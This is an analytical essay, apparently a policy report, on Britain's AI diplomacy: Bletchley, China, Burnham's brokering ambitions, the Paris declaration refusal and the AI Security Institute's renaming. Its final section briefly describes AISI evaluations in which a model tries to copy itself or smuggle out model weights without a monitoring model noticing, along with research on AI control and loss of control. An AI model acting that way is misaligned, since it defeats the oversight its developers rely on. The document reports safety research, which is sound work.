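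British lobbying may have added to the pressure to end the June ban, but nobody has shown that it made a difference. Pressure also came from Anthropic, which negotiated with the Commerce Department, and from more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, who signed an open letter. Defenders can fairly say that private influence rarely leaves a public trace, but that also makes the claimed benefit very difficult to check.

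Cavanaugh and Singer, by contrast, think Britain gains influence when the larger powers need something from it. They want Britain to back companies such as the chip designers Fractile and OLIX, partly so that it has something to offer the United States and China in return for their capabilities. Chatham House gave Burnham similar advice that July, to build the national strengths and alliances that give a middle power leverage. Agreeing with Washington is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of influence, though it may help a British company find American customers.

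### Truss and the value of a Chinese signature

On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit, Truss published a letter asking Sunak to withdraw China's invitation. She was "deeply disturbed" that he would welcome a state that had used technology to oppress millions of people. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", according to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. She reminded Sunak that his deputy, Oliver Dowden, had decided in 2020 to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. She said no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, "given their cavalier attitude to international law". She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead.

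Another former Conservative leader, Iain Duncan Smith, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Yet Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, called the invitation "broadly good news". He said that China might watch what others were doing and then go its own way, but that shutting it out before the conversation had begun was a mistake (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*).

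Truss's doubt about compliance is reasonable, but the Bletchley Declaration contained no binding rules, so China had almost nothing to break. A stronger version of her argument is that a promise so easy to keep is not worth having, but that applies equally to the American signature. The Declaration did not bind Washington either, and fifteen months later a new administration refused to sign the Paris declaration. If such promises are worthless, Bletchley failed with both powers, and China's record is no special reason to exclude it.

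The espionage concern deserves more weight. The invitation came soon after the Westminster spying case, and Seely's worry about China watching the others reflected the same fear. But the Huawei comparison does not fit well, because Huawei's equipment would have sat inside British networks for years. At Bletchley, a Chinese vice-minister heard a discussion of risks that the governments largely published, and Britain kept China out of the testing agreement. The danger would grow if a later agreement required governments to share test results or details of security flaws with Beijing.

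Part of Truss's contrast between China and the West also no longer holds. Washington now treats AI as a tool of national security too, openly enough to cut off its allies, and Britain has put "security" in the name of its AI institute. Her point about surveillance and repression is still valid and is a reason to distrust the Chinese government, but people also negotiate with governments they distrust when they share a danger.

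A signature can still be useful if it keeps officials in contact. Matt Clifford's visit to Beijing before Bletchley required very little of Britain, and officials who have met once can reach each other faster in an emergency. The sceptics' best reply is that Washington and Beijing don't need London for this, since they held their own AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Britain would matter as a go-between only if direct talks broke down and both sides still trusted it to carry messages.

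Inviting China did little visible harm to Britain's relations with Washington in 2023, when the Americans still sent their vice-president, but the climate in 2026 is less friendly. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and he called a British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested that American officials could see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If they do, Britain could lose access by leading on AI safety, whether or not it invites China.

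## The case that Britain can be close to Washington and still bring China in

The third view is that Britain can keep its alliance with the United States, go on talking to China about AI, and help the two to agree. This became government policy under Andy Burnham. On the eve of the UN General Assembly debate in September 2026, he told reporters that Britain was "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI" and pointed to its relationships with the EU, the United States and China. According to Stanciuc, he added that Britain's expertise, including AISI's, could let it act as an "honest broker".

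Relationships and expertise are separate qualifications, and Burnham did not say which would persuade Beijing.

In his speech to the Assembly on 22 September, Burnham called Britain America's closest ally, said it also worked with China, and claimed that it could bring people together in a divided world (Teknisk Ukeblad). He wanted the G20 to agree on "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI (*UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN*, 2026). He also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure, but gave no details. Hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same audience that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI (Stan). Burnham nevertheless presented Britain as a possible bridge while countries grappled with AI, wars and threats from Moscow (Carter, *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*, 2026).

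### The reported turn from a "US-centric" strategy

Burnham had shown little sign of this plan before he took office. In mid-2026 Manthorpe found that Burnham's team did not regard AI as a priority in itself. The main evidence that he wanted a change of direction was the Financial Times story about leaving the "US-centric model", which relied on unnamed people around him.

One adviser said that "unfettered tech boosterism is a vote loser" and called Starmer's courtship of American technology companies a "geopolitical failure", according to the story as quoted by The London Economic. *Why Andy Burnham fears the future*, an article hostile to the change, gives a longer version of the quotation, in which the adviser complains that the approach "hasn't delivered on its intended aims" and has put Labour at odds with its voters. The London Economic also reported that the team was worried about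 jobs and wanted AI to work for British companies and the public.

These complaints are about American companies that promised more than they delivered, and about the electoral damage of being seen with them, not about China. The New Statesman cautiously welcomed the reported reset because the June restrictions on Anthropic's models had shown how dangerous it was to depend on a few American firms.

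Peter Franklin had asked in UnHerd whom Britain was supposed to pivot to. Matthijs and Harris (2026), in *Andy Burnham*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, expected it to turn to Europe, with closer cooperation on critical minerals, cloud computing and payment systems. They predicted that the fundamentals of the relationship with Washington would stay the same but the tone would cool, since Burnham called the relationship "critical" where British leaders usually say "special". RUSI's *Burnham’s Makerfield Test* reached much the same conclusion. Burnham had called the United States Britain's "most important security and defence ally" and would probably keep the nuclear and intelligence ties as they were. The defence partnership he announced in September fits that forecast. He seems to have wanted Britain to depend less on American technology companies commercially without weakening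 the alliance.

### The "strategic middle power"

The fullest argument for this position is *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins, 2026), which the director of Chatham House and two colleagues published a month before the UN speech. They call Britain a "strategic middle power". They think rivalry between the United States and China has made this role more valuable, because so many countries are looking for a path between the two powers' demands. They want Britain to use its G20 presidency to work with those countries on climate change and AI.

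They recommend cooperating cordially with Washington while being ready to disagree. They argue that Starmer's government found that trying not to provoke Trump did not fully protect it from retaliation, so Burnham should not drop policies he would otherwise want just to appease Trump. They recommend being "politely wary" towards Beijing. They say any British government has to trade off commerce, national security and the need to talk to China about global problems such as AI governance. They concede that critics can caricature this as a fudge, but think a country of Britain's size has no alternative.

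Chatham House had already published a shorter comment in July, which said that a strategy resting on closeness to the United States alone "looks less sensible with every passing day". The comment also said that none of its proposals would displace the American relationship. The frontier models and most of the computing power are still in the United States.

This argument supports having more friends better than it supports brokering. A broker helps two parties reach a deal, while a coalition of middle powers bargains with both. The partners Maddox and colleagues list are Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Brazil, India and the Gulf states. Their closing recommendations mention China only as an industrial competitor. The July comment envisages shared technology that would let middle powers pick "some battles with the US and China". RUSI's *Andy Burnham’s International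 Debut* also favours coalitions built around particular issues, including technology regulation.

A coalition could still help Britain act as a broker. If Britain arrived with a text that a dozen G20 members already supported, each superpower would find it more awkward to refuse. But either might conclude that Britain had organised those members against it.

### AISI and British industry as leverage

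In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment published three days after Burnham took office, Cavanaugh and Singer first set out what Britain has that the larger powers want. They cite AISI's early access to Anthropic's Mythos models and its work on the International AI Safety Report, the expert assessment commissioned at Bletchley. AISI brought together more than 100 experts for the report, with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments. Cavanaugh and Singer argue that this work let Britain shape what governments accept as known about advanced AI. They also say that Britain's skill in building AI for scientific research has drawn American and Chinese companies to do drug discovery there, although the only company they name, Isomorphic Labs, belongs to Google's American parent, Alphabet.

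Britain probably has more leverage with Washington than with Beijing. American companies get a skilled outside tester, and the American government gets a second opinion from an ally. What Beijing gets is less clear. AISI's most valuable knowledge is how unreleased American models behave, and Britain could hardly pass that on to China without losing access to those models. British chip designs might also interest Chinese buyers, but selling them would cause a row with Washington.

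Countries also use leverage for their own benefit. Cavanaugh and Singer focus mainly on how Britain can secure access to advanced AI and avoid geopolitical shocks, and they do not claim that a British chip company would help the United States and China agree. Both sides can still find a go-between useful when it has something to sell them, but they will reasonably ask what it wants for itself.

### Neutral, trusted or expert

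Calling Britain an honest broker can mean at least three things: that it is neutral, that China trusts it to be fair even though it is an American ally, or only that its technical judgement is good, much as someone who distrusts a government might still accept its laboratory's measurements. Bletchley is the obvious test of all three, because it is the only time Britain, as host, got the United States and China to agree to a text on AI.

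Burnham rejected neutrality when he called Britain America's closest ally, and Britain was not neutral in 2023 either. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, it reached agreements with the United States on shared AI safety standards, under which the American standards agency would liaise with the British AI taskforce, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*. China still attended and accepted a general statement, so neutrality evidently isn't necessary for that. Bletchley provides no evidence on whether a host would need to be neutral to secure an agreement with inspections.

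The second meaning has a precedent outside AI. In 1971 Pakistan, formally an American ally, carried messages between Richard Nixon's White House and Beijing and helped Henry Kissinger make his secret visit to China. Pakistan could do this despite the alliance because it also had close relations with China. Britain's relations with China are much weaker. Maddox and colleagues say that the government's indecision over a large new Chinese embassy in London compromised even Starmer's trip to Beijing in early 2026.

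Bletchley partly supports this second meaning. Beijing trusted Britain enough to attend and to agree to a shared text. Britain then kept China out of the second day's public gathering. It had warned that it might, which was honest in one sense, but it did not treat the two powers equally. A broker also needs each side to confide what it would settle for, and there is no sign that either government did so.

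Technical authority cannot explain why China attended, because Britain only launched AISI at the summit, and the taskforce that preceded it was a few months old and had produced little. The scientific report, in which China agreed to take part, is the part of Bletchley that best fits this third meaning. AISI's record is much stronger now, so anyone who thinks its expertise could bring China in has to base that argument on events after 2023.

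### Whether Beijing would see an independent Britain

The first objection is that Chinese officials will doubt that an American ally can mediate impartially between the United States and China. Burnham made this worse by promising an AI defence partnership with the United States in his speech. He attacked Russia by name and did not present the partnership as aimed at China, but Chinese officials would have reason to wonder which other states it was meant to defend against.

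Supporters can reply that the alliance did not keep Beijing away from Bletchley, though the text agreed there asked almost nothing of China.

Their better reply is that the alliance may be the reason to use Britain as an intermediary. Beijing has plenty of friendly countries that would host a meeting, but it might value one that can explain how Washington will react to a proposal and that American officials will listen to in private. A neutral country with no contacts in the White House would be little help with that.

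This reply only works if Britain has such influence, but in the summer of 2026 Starmer's government could not get an exemption from the June restrictions even for itself. Beijing has less reason to ask British officials about a decision that hurts China if they cannot predict or soften one that hurts Britain. Singer had a more modest aim in 2024, when he presented AI safety as one of the few areas where London and Beijing could usefully cooperate. Such cooperation needs no influence over Washington, but it would not make Britain a broker between Washington and Beijing.

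### Whether Washington would see disloyalty

The opposite worry is that Americans will ask why their closest ally wants to stand between Washington and Beijing. Trump has called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX". He had also described Burnham as "a nice guy" but "unfortunately" a liberal, according to *Britain's Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at UN* (2026), an Associated Press story in The New Indian Express from the day they first met.

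Burnham tried to head this off. He said he would look for "common ground", promised a measured approach to AI, and told reporters he did not want to be a "doom-monger". He also pointed out that Trump had acknowledged some of the risks. Maddox and colleagues also see an opening in the Trump administration's growing concern about new technology. They note that the Five Eyes intelligence partners, which include the United States, warned in June 2026 that more cyberattacks were probably imminent. They advise Britain to cultivate members of Congress, state legislators and industry leaders as well as the White House.

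Washington will evidently join a global agreement on AI when it likes the contents, despite Trump's hostility to global control of the technology. Earlier in September, all the G20 members, including China, backed American-led principles that favour existing regulators over new ones, as TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports. Burnham's later proposal for a Manchester Compact, which includes independent safety checks, would require a good deal more.

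Disagreeing with Washington still has consequences. By August the Technology Prosperity Deal was "essentially frozen", in the words of Maddox and colleagues, because of American objections to Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. Those disputes were over domestic policy, and nobody knows how Washington would respond to a British draft on AI that Beijing liked and Washington did not. China can also see whatever Burnham offers Trump as reassurance, such as the defence partnership, which makes it difficult for him to reassure Trump.

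### Whether expertise can stand in for trust

The last objection is that being good at testing models does not make an institute trusted. This seems right, though limited. AISI belongs to the government of an American ally, so a Chinese official could accept that its scientists are excellent and still assume that anything they learned about a Chinese system would reach Washington. AISI can study the Chinese models that anyone can download, but that doesn't require Beijing's trust, so doing it well is little evidence that AISI has that trust.

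Proponents reply that some useful work needs very little trust. British and Chinese experts can agree on how to measure whether a model helps with building a biological weapon, and each government can then run the test at home without showing the other its results. If Britain publishes a method, Chinese experts can check it themselves instead of taking Britain's word. AISI is well suited to this work, which could continue even while political relations were poor.

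It would not settle who inspects whom, or what happens to a country whose model fails inspection. Krasodomski wants the G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against losing control of powerful AI, and binding guardrails would require such decisions. Scientists can tell governments what to look for, but Washington and Beijing would still have to decide whether to allow outside inspections.

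## Why Britain did not sign the Paris declaration

France hosted the third summit in the Bletchley series in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Ministers said Britain refused to sign the resulting declaration because it was too vague and avoided the difficult security questions. Many observers suspected that Britain had simply followed the United States. Both could be partly true, and one way to weigh them is to ask whether Britain would have signed if the United States had.

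### What the declaration says and who signed it

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), usually called the Paris declaration, has six short clauses and a footnote that limits its scope to civil uses of AI. In the first two clauses, the signatories describe the summit, call for AI that respects human rights and is "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and promise to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

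Clause 3 of the declaration lists six priorities: wider access to AI, openness and trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and cooperation on international governance. It also describes three projects. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, launched a platform to support AI built in the public interest. An observatory would track AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories would study AI's effects on work.

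The last three clauses matter most for Britain's stated objections. In clause 4, on governance, the signatories "underline the need for a global reflection" on subjects from safety to copyright, note discussions elsewhere, and reaffirm support for a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI. In clause 5, they praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promise further work on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information. They do not mention cyber-attacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. Clause 6 lists coming meetings, including China's annual World AI Conference in Shanghai.

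The list of signatories published that day includes 56 countries and the Vatican, counting Estonia once although it appears twice. It also includes the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and several research bodies, which may be why newspapers gave totals from 57 to 66. Australia, Canada and New Zealand all signed, so Britain and the United States were the only Five Eyes members that did not. Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Turkey had all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but are also missing from the Paris list. Hallam (2025) reports in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that China's signature surprised some observers.

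### What Vance said

J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, addressed the summit on 11 February, during his first foreign trip in office. He opened by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists four American priorities: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and pursuing growth that benefits workers.

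Part of Vance's speech concerned Britain directly. He said his government was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and he warned that America "cannot and will not accept that". His main targets were European Union laws, but *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, Storyfa's copy of a report in The Times, pointed out that Britain was just beginning to enforce its own Online Safety Act.

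Vance also warned against working with China, without naming it. He said that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting yards away, according to a Guardian story that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. At dinner the night before, Vance had left the room just before Zhang got up to speak, according to a commentary in Worldcrunch.

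Washington never published its reasons for refusing. A diplomat from a signatory country who was at the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a copy of the newspaper's report. The Times reported that the Americans had also pushed France to remove words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". They probably objected more to the declaration's wording and outlook than to any particular commitment. Tasioulas and colleagues pointed out that the declaration lets countries regulate differently and that its aims on jobs resemble Vance's own.

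### The summit texts Britain did sign

Britain joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France set up with two UN bodies. The Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* and the coalition's membership page both list Britain as a participant. Joining involves no binding or financial commitment, according to Data Center Dynamics.

On cybersecurity, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a joint technical analysis of the risks by government agencies, led by France's national cybersecurity agency. The French published it on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. The junior technology minister Clark (2025) mentioned a third agreement, on AI's effects on the workforce, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP.

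Sources disagree on whether Britain signed anything at the summit. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Britain and America declined all three statements issued there, including one on military AI that 26 countries backed. The article was probably counting different documents, since Britain's name is on the sustainability and cybersecurity lists. If the article is right about the military statement, Britain complained that the leaders had avoided national security but declined to sign a statement on defence. Those positions are compatible, because a government can worry about AI-assisted attacks without wanting limits on its own weapons.

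The agreements show that Britain was willing to sign texts that used "sustainable", a word Washington disliked. But Britain gave up very little by signing them, and few people noticed.

### The official reasons

Starmer had sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to the summit in his place. On Monday 10 February, after the American objections had become public, Kyle told Politico that Britain "was in negotiations" and called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. The next day Downing Street at first refused to discuss what it called "live" talks and said only that Britain signed initiatives in its national interest, according to LBC's lunchtime report, *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025). When reporters asked whether Britain was following the American lead, Starmer's spokesperson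 said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position".

By late afternoon the government had issued a fuller statement, saying it agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Number 10 added that the text did not reflect Britain's "policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

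The spokesperson's claim not to know the American position is hard to believe, because the press had already reported Washington's objections. Perhaps the spokesperson meant that Washington had not formally told London its final decision.

The two substantive complaints are more credible. Clause 4 is vague because it does not say which government or body should do what, or by when. But the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain organised, was no more practical. Britain also signed a declaration at Seoul, so it had not previously treated vague wording as a reason to refuse.

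The security complaint is better founded. At Seoul, governments had agreed to work out thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a frontier model would become severely dangerous, and to develop proposals before the Paris summit. The Paris text does not mention thresholds. Transformer's *Leaked* had pointed out the omission the week before the summit, when it published a draft dated 30 January. It also reported that Anne Bouverot, the French official in charge of the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

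People with no wish to please Donald Trump made similar complaints. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the draft "a wasted opportunity". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, said the text did not build on the safety commitments of earlier summits, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain could have made the same case in detail, and made it well, but its statements never mentioned thresholds.

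Michael Birtwistle, Marcus's colleague at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with" (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Both official reasons concern things missing from the statement, so his remark weakens them less than it may seem to.

The official complaint that the declaration was too vague is harder to reconcile with the other explanations that came from the British side that day. A minister said there were "areas within the agreement" that Britain did not quite agree with, according to MLex's *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". Both complaints could be true of different parts of the text, but nobody said which part was restrictive. "Too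 restrictive" sounds much more like an American complaint than the official British one.

Parliament learned little more. When a peer asked whether the government would suggest any amendments, the science minister repeated the two reasons on 26 February and proposed no change (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Clark said in March that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security but could not reach agreement on every part. In July, five months after the summit, Twycross gave the same two reasons in almost the same words, and ministers had still not identified any sentence that Britain had wanted to add or remove.

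The draft declaration leaked on 30 January is almost word for word the final text. The EU's member governments finished approving the declaration on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), with Italy holding back only on whether to join the public-interest platform. France therefore had little room to rewrite it by the time Kyle spoke of negotiations.

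One sentence in the governance clause did change. In a copy of the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) dated 7 February, the signatories say they have worked towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In both the January draft and the final text, they only take note of discussions elsewhere. The clause therefore became slightly vaguer again in the last few days, and no public record shows who wanted that. If Britain was pressing for practical clarity, it failed, as the Americans did in trying to remove "inclusive" and "sustainable" from the title.

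### The delayed AI bill

The other main evidence about motive concerns a short AI bill that Labour ministers had intended to publish within months of taking office in July 2024, but did not. It would have required companies to give AISI their large AI models for testing. The day before Britain refused to sign in Paris, Kyle still said that mandatory testing would go ahead and would cover American companies. He also pledged not to soften online safety rules to appease Washington.

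Two weeks later, The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that the bill, originally due before Christmas, would not appear before the summer. One of three Labour sources told the newspaper that the bill was "properly in the background". Another said that ministers had a version ready months earlier but that Trump's election had left its future uncertain, and that ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. This concern was also practical, because AISI could examine unreleased models only if the laboratories, most of them American, chose to cooperate.

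Vallance had told MPs earlier in February that there was "no bill at the moment", although Kyle had suggested in December that one was well advanced. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, asked whether the bill's absence was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. The government said it was still committed to legislation and would hold a consultation. Twycross repeated the commitment in July, adding that any law had to fit "a broader global approach to AI security". Kyle later spoke of a wider bill that would also cover copyright and would probably come after May 2026, according to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*.

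The sources were anonymous, and Washington was not the only possible cause of the delay. Artists were campaigning hard against the government's separate copyright plans, and some observers had noticed Labour becoming less keen on AI regulation while Joe Biden was still president. But the bill was delayed, and the sources were quite specific about the effect of Trump's election.

On 12 February the communities minister Alex Norris was asked on Sky News whether Britain had sided with the new American administration, and he replied "that's not how we make decisions", according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because by the Guardian's account ministers were siding with the administration in another AI decision, over a law that would have forced American companies to submit their models. The two decisions differ, though, in that the law would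 have burdened those companies and a British signature in Paris would not have.

### Whether Britain followed Washington

If Britain decided purely on its own judgement, we would expect it to have raised its objections before it knew the American position, asked France for specific changes, and been ready to refuse even if Washington signed. If it was following Washington, we would expect it to have decided late, given reasons general enough to fit almost any declaration, and tried to avoid other open disagreements with the Americans.

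The timing favours the second explanation, though not strongly. Press reports of American objections came first, then reports that Britain would not sign, then the refusal. A country negotiating in good faith until the last moment might look the same from outside. Britain also had reason to be careful about trade that week, because Trump had just decided on steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect it. London was not planning to retaliate immediately. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes media accounts that treated the AI bill's delay as part of a wider effort to stay aligned with Washington and avoid tariffs.

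The best argument that Britain decided independently is that it and the US seemed to want opposite things. Britain said the declaration did too little on governance and security, while Vance wanted less regulation and less talk of safety. The Law Gazette said the two had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", and CSIS also described their reasons as very different. But a government that secretly wanted to side with Washington would also have needed to give its own reasons, so the difference is weak evidence of independence. The anonymous "too restrictive" remark also makes their positions look closer.

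Britain's willingness to sign other texts is also weak evidence, because it fits both explanations. Kyle's promise on online safety is stronger evidence, because he made it publicly, against American wishes, a day before Britain refused to sign. It suggests that Britain was not generally taking American instructions on technology policy, but not that it ignored Washington over this declaration.

Britain would probably have signed the declaration if the United States had. It had signed non-binding declarations alongside the United States at Bletchley and Seoul, and it said it agreed with much of this one. Its other Five Eyes partners presumably share many of its security concerns, and they did not think the gaps in the text justified refusing. If Britain had refused while the United States signed, it would have been the only Five Eyes country to stay out, in a summit series it had started,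 and would have offended France over a non-binding text.

Herbie Bradley, a former AISI employee, suggested before the summit how the two motives could fit together. He told Transformer that the draft said "effectively nothing except for platitudes". He thought signing it would not be in the new American administration's interests, and that if Washington declined, Britain should "strongly consider" declining too. Bradley had left the institute, so his view is not evidence of what ministers thought. But if the declaration was worth little, Britain lost little by refusing it, and the American refusal gave it a reason to do so. The official reasons could therefore have been sincere even if Britain was also following Washington.

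UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, was glad that the decision not to sign kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Critics such as Full Fact worried about Britain's credibility on AI safety. Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data said it was unclear whether Britain objected to any part of the text or was trying to stay on good terms with Trump and American investors.

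Britain most likely refused to sign because the United States refused, and the weakness of the text made the decision easier. No public document can confirm this, since it depends on what Britain would have done if Washington had signed. Nothing in the public record shows that the Americans asked Britain to refuse. The government may well have concluded on its own that signing would irritate Trump and bring few benefits.

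### Which documents would settle it

Britain's comments on the French drafts would be the best evidence. The official account would look much stronger if officials asked in January for a passage on thresholds or on AI-assisted attacks, before they knew that Washington was likely to refuse, and much weaker if they mostly asked for small changes and were preparing to sign. The French government should have copies, and could release them without waiting for London.

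The advice that civil servants sent to Kyle and Starmer would matter almost as much, particularly its date and whether its recommendations depended on what the Americans did. Diplomatic cables from Washington and Paris, and notes of any meeting between Kyle and the American delegation, would show whether anyone had asked Britain to stay out. British government records normally become public after 20 years, but officials can withhold them for longer if they might damage foreign relations, so these papers may not appear before the mid-2040s.

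Memoirs will come sooner, but Starmer, Kyle and Mandelson all have reasons to present the decision in a particular way. If any of them admitted that Britain would have signed had the Americans done so, the admission would still be hard to dismiss, because it would contradict what the government said at the time.

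## What changed when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) was now the AI Security Institute. The timing made it look like a second gesture to Washington. Vance had told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios, which reported the change before the announcement, noted that Britain was dropping the word "safety" as the Trump administration moved away from safety as a primary goal.

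Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same. AISI has published enough about itself, before and after, to check that.

### The announcement in Munich

The government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out the changes. AISI would form a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study how AI helps people commit crimes, including making images of child sexual abuse. It would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, to assess frontier models. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

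The same day, while promising tougher scrutiny of AI companies, the government announced a partnership with one of them, Anthropic. The agreement, negotiated by a separate Sovereign AI unit, was mainly a plan to explore how AI could improve public services and speed up scientific research, rather than a security arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would also keep working with AISI.

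Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to that sort of closeness and wanted testing "insulated from industry partnerships". Her main concern was military use, and she did not mention bias. She welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate the risks of military use. But she took the work with Dstl as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI in defence, and she feared that superficial testing in the name of security would give unready systems a "clean chit". AISI's rules partly address this fear, since it does not certify any model as safe. But a company or a defence ministry can still tell people that AISI has tested a system, and few of them will know how thoroughly.

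### Kyle's explanation

Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, the committee chair. He wrote that the new name better reflected AISI's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and matched what the public expected of such a body. Other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He also cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

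Kyle's statement that the institute's work "won't change" is in the press release, not the letter. He made a similar point in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter, in which he said the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

The word "always" is wrong, at least on paper, because the technology department's founding plan for the institute made societal impacts one of four testing priorities, alongside misuse, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination as societal impacts.

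Kyle was closer to the truth about what AISI did. *Our First Year*, published in November 2024 by Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, described tests for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous behaviour, weak safeguards and effects on society. It did not mention bias, so AISI seems to have neglected the subject before the minister formally removed it.

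The promise to stay away from freedom of speech is odd, because the founding plan covered disinformation but gave AISI no power over what people may say. The most likely audience was American. At the same conference on the same day, Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing free speech.

### What AISI worked on before and after

Loss of control stayed on AISI's research agenda after the name change. *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025 according to the trade body techUK (2025), lists "autonomous systems" as one of six risk areas, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science (mostly biology and chemistry), criminal misuse, societal resilience and human influence. AISI had built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model does a legitimate job while trying to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that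 make up a trained AI system) without a second model noticing.

AISI's alignment team, which works on keeping AI systems acting as their makers intend, was blunter in *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, posted the next day. It said it was concerned with systems that pursue seriously harmful plans outside human control, and that it knew of no technical safeguard that would be reliable once AI passed human-level general ability. The team sketches the argument that a system is safe, looks for gaps, and turns them into well-defined problems for specialists in established fields.

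Funding for this research grew after the renaming. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by AISI, had over £15 million in August 2025, according to *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025). By February 2026 it had £27 million and a first group of 60 projects, according to AISI. Companies, philanthropists and other governments supply part of the money, so Britain's own spending is less than the total. Still, Ilott and Leung described no comparable fund in 2024, when AISI's outside grants were for systemic risks and new tests.

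AISI also became bigger and somewhat more open. It had 23 technical researchers in early 2024, according to its progress report, and more than 100 technical staff by 2026, according to its website. It tested 16 models in its first year, according to Ilott and Leung, and had tested more than 30 in total according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). In December 2025 AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then it had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour, but by 2025 the best models completed more than 40%.

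AISI also continued its research on society, with a different emphasis. Its first paper in *Science* was a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. The study has little bearing on discrimination, but it isn't narrowly about military or criminal uses of AI either.

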